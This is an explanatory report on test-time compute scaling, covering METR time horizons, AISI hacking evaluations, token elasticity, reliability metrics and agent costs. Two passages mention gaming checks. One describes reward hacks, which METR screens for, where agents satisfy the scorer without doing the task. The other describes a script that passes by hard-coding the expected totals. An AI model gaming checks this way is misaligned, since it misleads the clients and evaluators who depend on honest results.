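# How test-time compute scaling transfers to reliability in professional tasks

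## What do test-time compute, time horizon and reliability mean?

Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to perform a task. Users can often choose how much the model uses. More computation tends to improve the results, because the model can work through more steps, check its work and start again when an approach fails. Test-time compute scaling, or inference scaling, means deliberately increasing this computation and measuring how much the results improve.

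The gain matters a good deal where AI systems do paid work, such as writing software or checking accounts, because a buyer needs to know how often a system gets the job right. A system that succeeds on one try in five and a system that succeeds on four in five can both do the job, in a sense, but even the second may not be reliable enough for somebody who has to sign off the result.

### Tokens, agents and budgets

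Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word. Providers bill by the token, so evaluators usually count test-time compute in tokens too. An agent works in a loop, rather than writing one answer as a plain chatbot does. The language model takes an action with a tool, such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result, and picks its next action. Each turn uses tokens, so evaluators limit the cost by setting a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt before they stop it.

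David Rein, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), describes a small job in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Someone needs a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a data file of 50 or 100 rows. Suppose the rows are expense claims, the client wants monthly totals, and the dates come in several formats, so a skilled person needs about 25 minutes.

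An agent with 100,000 tokens for this task can use them serially or in parallel. Serial use puts them all into one long attempt. The agent writes a script, runs it, finds that March is missing, traces the fault to some rows that put the month before the day, fixes the script and runs it again. Parallel use divides the tokens among several independent attempts, such as five of 20,000 each. The attempts can't share what they find, so each has to discover the date problem itself, but a bad early guess in one can't spoil the others. At the end, someone has to choose among five scripts, which may give different totals for March.

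To measure how extra tokens affect an agent's score on a set of tasks, evaluators run the same agent at several token budgets and plot the score against the budget. This plot is the agent's capability curve. The score may be the share of tasks solved or a time horizon.

### How METR builds a time horizon

The percentage of tasks an agent solves depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale that people can understand without knowing the test. It is based on human time, the time a task takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time of tasks it has a 50% chance of completing.

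METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the programmer has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and must infer the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

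Professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed doing most of these tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people need 15, 25 and 42 minutes for the expense job, its human time is 25 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 27. METR excludes failed attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on estimates.

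The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Kwa and colleagues scored every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents now get six runs per task. Each run has a token limit and a time limit, so every published horizon is measured at a particular budget. Staff afterwards look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and check whether the token budget was large enough.

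The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the agent's 50% horizon and b the slope. When t equals h, p is one half for any b. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^b, so doubling t divides them by 2^b. With a large b, success drops sharply around h. With a small b, it declines gradually, and the agent fails at some quite short tasks but completes an occasional very long one.

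A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured in human time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Separate jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

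METR's scale also measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real code changes from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a two-hour task on METR's scale could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The kind of work matters at least as much. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times below those for software.

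### From the 50% to the 80% horizon

Half the time is a low standard for paid work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. It follows from the same curve. Set p to 0.8: then 1 + (t/h)^b must equal 1/0.8, or 1.25, which leaves (t/h)^b = 0.25. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)

According to METR figures from 2025, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is 0.18 times the 50% horizon, and 0.25^(1/b) equals 0.18 when the slope b is about 0.8. With this slope, the formula gives GPT-5 roughly a two-in-three chance of completing a one-hour task and a little over a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 68 minutes, so the 50% horizon alone leaves out much of what a client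 would want to know. The gap was similar across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, corresponding to slopes between 1 and about 0.8.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

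Time horizon estimates are uncertain. GPT-5's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon, and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Estimates of longer horizons have been even less certain, because METR's suite held few very long tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The correction also raised 80% horizons slightly, so the fitted curves became steeper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected 12-hour estimate.

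Errors in the human completion times also affect time horizons, but METR's analysis treats those times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption and found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is better supported than any single horizon estimate.

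The assumed shape of the curve is a further problem for the 80% figure. The logistic formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 3-minute task and a 30-minute task are about equally hard for an AI, while a 5-hour task is much harder. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate produces a large change in the horizon, so the exact figure should be treated with caution.

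### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. The expense job, at 25 minutes, sits exactly on GPT-5's 80% horizon, so take its reliability to be 0.8. Two other quantities follow for k independent attempts. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is pass@k (read "pass at k"), and the probability that all of them succeed is pass^k ("pass to the k"):

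pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 0.999, while pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The agent will almost certainly produce at least one correct script in five, but it has only a one in three chance of getting all five right. Pass@5 is relevant to a client who orders five scripts and can tell which one is correct. If a client instead has the agent do the job from scratch every month and files the result without checking it, pass^5 is the relevant figure, and there is about a two in three chance that at least one set of totals will be wrong after five months.

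Taking p from the horizon curve was a shortcut. The curve gives an average over tasks of a certain length, and the tasks behind the average can differ widely. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, the average is 50%, just as if every task were a coin flip, but repeated attempts turn out very differently:

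| | Every task a coin flip | Always, never and coin flip, a third each |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one of five succeeds | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| All five succeed | 0.03 | 0.34 |

An agent's reach is the share of tasks it can solve in at least some attempts, here about two thirds. More attempts of the same kind cannot take the agent past its reach. GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks every time, so a client could have relied on it for those tasks if they had known which ones they were. However, an agent with a true reliability of 0.9 would pass six runs out of six slightly more than half the time, so a perfect record doesn't prove perfect reliability. METR reports no 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks.

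### What makes work verifiable

Someone or something has to pick a correct script out of the five. A verifier is anything that judges whether a result is correct, such as a human reviewer or a test suite, which runs the code and compares its output with known answers. With a perfect verifier, the client of the expense job gets a correct script more than 999 times in 1,000, but without a verifier the client has to pick at random, and the probability of getting a correct script is 0.8, the same as with one attempt. Some experiments also give the agent oracle feedback, which means the experimenters tell it truthfully whether its submission is correct, usually so that it can try again. Few clients can give such feedback, and a score with oracle feedback is best read as an upper limit on what the same agent would deliver without it.

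Press accounts such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) call a task "verifiable" if a computer can check success automatically. For professional work, the check should also be quick, cost little compared with the work itself, and measure something close to what the client wants.

Cost and speed matter because an agent may use the check many times in one attempt, correcting its work after each failure. They also matter in training. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. That makes the two fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Evaluators also prefer tasks that are easy to check automatically,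 for practical reasons. In the AXRP interview, Rein gives creative fiction as a counterexample, because it is hard to write a program that decides whether a story is good.

Making sure the work does what the client wants is harder, even for 30 lines of code. A bookkeeper can work out twelve monthly totals by hand, and a test can compare the script's output with them in a second. But if the test file contains no claims in foreign currency, a script that adds euros to dollars will pass, and the client will find out when someone claims expenses from a trip abroad. A script with the twelve expected totals typed into it would also pass. An audit is even harder to check. The client can confirm a reported error by following it up in the books, but has no similarly easy way to confirm that the auditor missed nothing.

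## How much longer are the tasks an agent completes when it may spend more tokens?

A published time horizon applies only to the token budget used to measure it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents given 20 times as many tokens could complete cybersecurity tasks six to seven times as long at the same 80% success rate.

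### How AISI compared the budgets

AISI's tasks are "capture the flag" hacking exercises. The agent receives a small test system and has to exploit a weakness in it to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. The right string proves that the agent succeeded, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. To determine how long the tasks take humans, AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

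*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which ten models made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. This is a fairly mild form of oracle feedback, since a hacker who finds a flag usually recognizes it without being told.

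The token counts are large because an agent rereads the record of its work at every turn, and the evaluators count those tokens again each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, it is 130,000 tokens long after 65 turns, but the agent has processed about 4.3 million tokens. A budget of 2.5 million would have run out at turn 50. No model can hold 50 million tokens in its context at once, so on long runs the agent replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

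AISI used the same runs to measure success at different budgets. If an agent finds the flag after 8 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any budget below 8 million and a success at any budget above it. For each budget, AISI fitted a logistic curve to the resulting success rates and read off the agent's 80% horizon.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models of the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

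The 14-hour figure is the weaker of the two large figures. It exceeds the length of any task the agents attempted, since the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

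Such high scores also make the horizon hard to estimate. A logistic curve places the horizon where successes give way to failures, but an agent that solves nearly every task has almost no failures. The estimate from an ordinary fit can then rise without limit. AISI wrote in May that horizons became "impossible to calculate" without the 2.5 million token cap. For the July study it used a penalized fit, which discourages extreme values and so always gives a finite estimate. When failures are scarce, however, that estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

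### From two horizons to an elasticity

Economists describe a relation like this with an elasticity. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) defines it as the ratio of the changes in the logarithms of two quantities. For horizons and tokens:

elasticity = ln(new horizon / old horizon) / ln(new budget / old budget)

For the recent model, the horizon grew 6-fold while the token budget grew 20-fold, an elasticity of ln 6 / ln 20 = 0.60. For the frontier, the horizon grew 7-fold for the same increase in budget, an elasticity of ln 7 / ln 20 = 0.65. If the elasticity stays constant, the horizon grows in proportion to the budget raised to that power, so multiplying the horizon by m takes m^(1/elasticity) times as many tokens.

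| | One recent model | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at 2.5 million tokens | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 80% horizon at 50 million tokens | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| Elasticity | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Tokens needed for twice the horizon | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| Tokens needed for ten times the horizon | 47 times | 35 times |

At an elasticity of 0.60 to 0.65, doubling the token budget lengthens the horizon by a little over half. If the elasticity were 1, the horizon would double.

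These numbers are rough. If "around 40 minutes" could mean anything from 35 to 45, and "around 4 hours" anything from 3.5 to 4.5, the elasticity could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.68. Making the horizon ten times longer would then take between 30 and 90 times the tokens. Two points also can't show whether the elasticity changes as the token budget grows. An agent that gained most of its extra hours between 2.5 and 10 million tokens would have the same average elasticity as one that was still gaining steadily at 50 million, but only the second would gain much from 100 million.

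Cutting runs short may also exaggerate the gain from more tokens. An agent with 50 million tokens can explore for the first 2 million, whereas an agent told it has only 2.5 million might immediately try the most likely weakness. METR therefore recommends telling agents their budget, but says the size of the effect in practice is unclear. If agents do better when they plan for a small budget, the true horizon at 2.5 million tokens is longer than the estimate from the shortened runs, and the elasticity is lower.

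Other measurements of the elasticity fall above and below AISI's range. Safety researchers at Lyptus Research also study hacking tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, an elasticity of 0.76. On software tasks the gains tapered off sooner, at least for a model from late 2025. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that tokens beyond 5 million had only a modest effect.

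A constant elasticity would also help to explain an earlier result. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a test has as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, and so on for each further doubling. With a constant elasticity, each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so about the same number of new tasks fall within the horizon each time. The success rate then rises by about the same amount with each doubling until the test runs out of longer tasks.

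### The elasticity has been rising

AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article on the July study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

If both trends are right, the elasticity can't have been constant over that year. With a doubling time of 79 days at 2.5 million tokens, the middle of the range, the horizon at that budget doubles 4.6 times in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, the horizon at 50 million tokens doubles 7.4 times. The ratio of the second horizon to the first therefore grows by 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold. Since that ratio was also seven at the end of the year, it must have been close to one at the start, when the extra tokens would have barely lengthened the best agents'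 horizon.

That seems too neat to take literally, but it agrees with what AISI saw in March. Older models tended to plateau quickly because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a bigger budget mostly just raised the cost. Models from November 2025 onwards could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. McFadyen and colleagues broke the progress down by task and found that newer models mostly gained by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less even across tests, but they were clear on the hacking tasks.

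The evidence is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful token budget also grows over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Newer models might therefore benefit from larger budgets without gaining more from each token. AISI's two budgets can't distinguish a larger useful budget from a larger gain per token, because either would widen the gap between results at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

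An elasticity from mid-2026 describes models that newer ones have overtaken. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two models in its title solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Exercises of up to 12 hours can reveal little difference between such models when the token budget is large.

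When GPT-5.5 has to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, its horizon is about 3 minutes, a fortieth of the 2 hours that frontier agents reached with 2.5 million tokens. If an elasticity of 0.60 to 0.65 held at such small budgets, a 3-minute horizon would correspond to roughly 5,000 to 9,000 tokens, which is at least the right order of magnitude for a question and a direct answer. The comparison is rough because a test of immediate answers has to use questions that a single reply can settle, while breaking into a system takes many steps.

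### How many tokens a task needs

AISI also examined how many tokens a given task needs. It found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, then plotted that number against how long the task takes a human. The software attempts came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the hacking attempts came from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

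On logarithmic scales the points scatter around a straight line, which means that the relation is a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)^a

Here c is a constant and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Tokens are on the vertical axis and human time on the horizontal, so the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time. A task ten times as long needs 5 times the tokens if a is 0.7 and 10 times if a is 1.0. Reading the exponent as the growth of human time with tokens would make long tasks appear to need more tokens than the fit implies.

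AISI illustrates the law with round figures: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a week's work. These figures don't match the fitted exponents. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60 times and tokens grow about 1,000 times, which implies an exponent of 1.7 (ln 1,000 / ln 60). From an hour to a 40-hour week, the same calculation gives 1.9. The table instead applies the fitted exponents, starting from one million tokens for a one-hour task.

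| Human time | AISI's round figure | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 57,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 hour | millions | 1 million | 1 million |
| 40 hours | billions | 13 million | 40 million |

The gap remains even if the wording is read loosely. If an hour-long task took 9 million tokens, a task lasting a 40-hour week would take 360 million at an exponent of 1.0. Swapping the axes doesn't close the gap either, since exponents of 0.7 to 1.0 for task length as a function of tokens would become 1.0 to 1.4 for tokens as a function of task length.

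One of AISI's own examples is consistent with the fitted exponent. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, takes a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, about the same rate as a one-hour task that takes one or two million. At that rate, a task that takes a human a 40-hour week would need 60 million tokens.

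The round figures may describe what agents typically use, including on long failed runs, while the fit uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens. Rereading could also make token use rise steeply with length among short tasks, because total tokens grow with roughly the square of the number of turns until the agent starts to summarize. The figure for a week probably relies on other evidence, such as MirrorCode, a test in which one model used up to a billion tokens on a rebuilding job worth weeks of human work. The difference between 60 million and a billion tokens is large when planning a budget. The fitted exponent has more data behind it for tasks of up to about a day of human work, but neither number has much support for longer tasks.

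### What noise does to the slope

The fitted exponent has problems of its own. Human times are uncertain, and errors in the variable on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. Suppose some tasks get human times that are too long by chance. Those tasks move to the right in the plot while their token counts stay where they are, so they sit below the true line. Tasks with times that are too short move to the left and sit above it. The cloud of points gets wider but no taller, and the best line through it is less steep:

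fitted exponent = true exponent × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true log times across tasks, and E is the variance of the errors. If the true times typically vary by a factor of 10 and the errors by a factor of 2.3, V is 1 and E is 0.13 in base-10 logarithms, and a true exponent of 1.0 would be measured as 0.88. The errors would typically have to be a factor of 4.5 for it to be measured as 0.7. Errors that large seem unlikely for timed tasks, though perhaps not for tasks whose times experts only estimated.

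Noise also makes it wrong to invert the exponent to estimate how long a task an agent can complete with a given number of tokens. Fitting time against tokens gives a different line from fitting tokens against time. The product of the two exponents equals the square of the correlation, which is less than 1 unless the points lie exactly on a line. If the correlation is 0.8 and the exponent for tokens against time is 0.85, the exponent for time against tokens is 0.64 / 0.85, or 0.75, whereas inverting 0.85 would give 1.18.

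For individual coding jobs, the correlation between how long a task would take a person and how many tokens an agent uses may be weak. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' difficulty ratings with the tokens that agents used on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.32. Of the tasks that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task of over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks of over an hour used fewer tokens than the average short one. Some of this weakness comes from the narrow range of task lengths, since very few of the tasks would take a person more than four hours. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range, which makes a trend easier to see through the same amount of scatter but doesn't make it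 easier to predict what a particular two-hour job will cost.

### What the successful runs leave out

AISI's plot includes a task only if some agent solved it. Nearly all tasks of a few minutes are included. The tasks of many hours that agents solved are likely to be ones that suit an AI, for instance because they involve a lot of reading, which a model does quickly. The long tasks that need many tokens are missing, some because they needed more than the token budget allowed. Their absence lowers the right-hand end of the line and makes the exponent too low.

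Using only the success that took the fewest tokens has the opposite effect and makes the line steeper. Many models solve a short task, so its minimum comes from many successful runs, one of which may have used unusually few tokens. A long task that only two models can solve has far fewer successful runs, so an unusually low count is less likely. The minimum is therefore further below the typical token count for short tasks than for long ones. This effect may be small among runs by a single model. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a particular task varies little on a logarithmic scale. Differences between models could matter more, especially because the software data covers models from a span of nearly three years.

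The true exponent is probably higher than the fitted one, because errors in human completion times and missing tasks both lower the fitted value. A true value somewhat above 1.0 wouldn't be surprising.

A higher exponent would also help reconcile the token needs of tasks with the elasticity of horizons. Suppose that tokens grow with human time to the power a, and that the scatter around the line is equally wide for short and long tasks. Then, at every task length, the budget that covers 80% of attempts is a fixed multiple of the tokens used by the attempt that uses the fewest, and the 80% horizon grows as the budget to the power 1/a. With a between 0.7 and 1.0, the elasticity should be 1.0 to 1.4, about double the 0.60 to 0.65 in AISI's data. This simple model would match the observed elasticity only if a were about 1.5 to 1.7.

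Bias in the exponent might explain part of that difference, but I expect most of it comes from the assumption of equal scatter. The report's evidence can't measure this directly.

An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a long task, and if it can't recover, extra tokens only prolong the failure. The successful run that used the fewest tokens, out of all agents' runs, avoided such mistakes, while an 80% horizon requires a single agent to avoid or repair them four times in five. A task ten times as long may therefore need only ten times the tokens in the best case, but 35 to 47 times as many when the agent has to succeed reliably.

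### Bigger jobs or a higher price per hour

Whether such budgets are affordable depends on how much human work the tokens replace. For the 25-minute expense script described earlier, a programmer at $120 an hour would charge $50, and an agent might charge $1, or 2% of that. If the agent's bill rises to $8 because the job is eight times as long, the programmer's price rises to $400 and the agent still costs 2% as much. If the bill rises to $8 because the agent spends more tokens on the same script, the agent costs 16% as much as the programmer.

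In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for spending more relative to the human cost. Progress of that kind is limited because the agent eventually costs as much as the person, a limit that doesn't apply when the agent completes larger tasks at the same spending per hour of human work. Greenblatt expects each model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first and then level off, with better models staying proportional for longer. Where results are easy to check, he guesses that a long stretch follows in which 8 times the compute doubles the horizon, an elasticity of one third.

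In AISI's results, agents with larger token budgets complete longer tasks but also use more tokens for each hour the task would take a human. At the frontier, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthens the horizon 7-fold, from 2 hours to 14. Tokens per human hour therefore rise by a factor of 2.9, from 1.25 million to 3.6 million. For the recent model with the 4-hour horizon, they rise by a factor of 3.3. Task length no longer grows in proportion to budget for these agents, but their returns are considerably better than Greenblatt guessed.

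In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising from one model to the next. If so, each new record horizon would be less practical to pay for, and real use would fall further behind METR's trend. He calculated the hourly cost from a METR chart of horizon against spending, dividing the cost of reaching a horizon by its length. Each model had a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost was lowest. That lowest cost ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 at best for human engineers.

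Beyond the sweet spot, costs rose steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at 2 hours. The total cost therefore rose about 25-fold, from $10 to $240, while the horizon grew 2.7-fold. That is an elasticity of 0.31, close to Greenblatt's one third. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where it would still fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence of an exponential rise. He cautioned that there were few models and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive one.

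METR's records of individual runs point to a much lower cost. The spending in Ord's chart is a limit per task, and most runs finish well below it. A 50% horizon also depends on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore tends to overstate the cost per hour. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas reaching a horizon in that range took a limit of more than $10.

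Across successive models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. Progress barely slowed when agents' spending was capped at a thirty-second of the human cost, with horizons still doubling about every three months. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, but including failed runs doesn't produce a rising trend either, though it raises the median for some models, including o3. The longer horizons up to that point therefore came mostly from models completing larger tasks at a similar cost per hour of human work, and Ord's worry applies mainly to the last part of each model's curve.

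The same correction applies to AISI's budgets. In the March study, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At $120 an hour, 14 hours of an expert's time would cost $1,680. Prices differ between models, but even if the rate per hour tripled, the agent would still cost far less than the expert on tasks like these, excluding the cost of checking the result.

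Cheap runs can still waste money if they have little chance of success. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposed dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success was high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again once the extra tokens went mostly to runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who can recognize a success and retry after a failure. A client who gets only one attempt may have reason to pay for a larger budget.

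## Which kinds of task benefit from more compute?

Larger token budgets help a great deal on hacking tasks and hard mathematics, but hardly at all on medical questions. Software tasks fall in between, and the gain depends on where the measurement starts. The broadest evidence comes from the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which includes the hacking runs described above.

### Five tests under the same rules

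Six models took part in the main experiment, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They attempted five sets of tasks:

- TerminalBench 2.0: 86 jobs that an agent does by typing commands, with automatic tests of the result.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software, also with automatic tests.
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.
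- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): 100 expert questions from many fields, none of them multiple choice.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, in which a language model grades the reply against a checklist written by physicians.

The agents could run commands and programs on the first three sets but had no tools for HLE and HealthBench. The budget per attempt was 5 million tokens on HLE, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the rest. McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier AISI runs on hacking tests, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens for the 71 flag-hunting tasks and up to 100 million for the network attack The Last Ones.

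Most published evaluations accept one answer per attempt. Here an agent could submit up to 999 times, and after each submission it received a message suggesting that it refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The agent also received oracle feedback in half the runs, and in the rest it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition. A run ended when the agent ran out of tokens, when an agent with feedback got the answer right, or when a second language model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

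Newer models have since replaced all six models in the June study. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a November test of agents that tune the infrastructure for training and running AI models, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with a context limit of 1 million tokens. The agents in the June study had to start summarizing their work at 130,000 tokens. The June scores are therefore out of date, but the differences between kinds of task may last longer because they depend partly on the tasks.

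### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To find out what ordinary evaluations miss, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the largest budget evaluators usually allow with scores at their own, higher limit. The budgets differ so much between tests that the raw gains are hard to compare. The last column of the table therefore shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the raw gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the higher budget to the lower one.

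| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the size of the increase, extra tokens helped almost as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the token budget grew by just 37%, compared with a tenfold increase on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because the TerminalBench gain varied by about a point between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, scores had levelled off.

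The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and HLE, are uncertain. FrontierMath has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved. On HLE, the gain varied between models by more than the average gain. OpenAI's models levelled off much earlier than Anthropic's, and without feedback they levelled off before reaching the usual budget.

AISI reports a much larger gain for software, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Most of the difference comes from where each comparison starts. Evaluators usually limit TerminalBench to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, or 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro to between 50 and 250 turns, or 0.5 to 16 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of each range, whereas AISI started near the bottom.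 The median time limit on TerminalBench is 15 minutes, so AISI's starting point is closer to normal practice for most of that benchmark's tasks.

The 25% is probably also a relative increase. AISI gives a similar figure, 22%, for mathematics and academic questions, which can't mean percentage points if HLE scores rose by only 9.3 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, scores rose 11.7 points to a final average of 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%, which is close to AISI's figure. Final scores on the two software tests averaged about two thirds, so a relative gain of 25% would take them from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points. More tokens do help with software, but most of the gain comes at budgets that some evaluators already allow.

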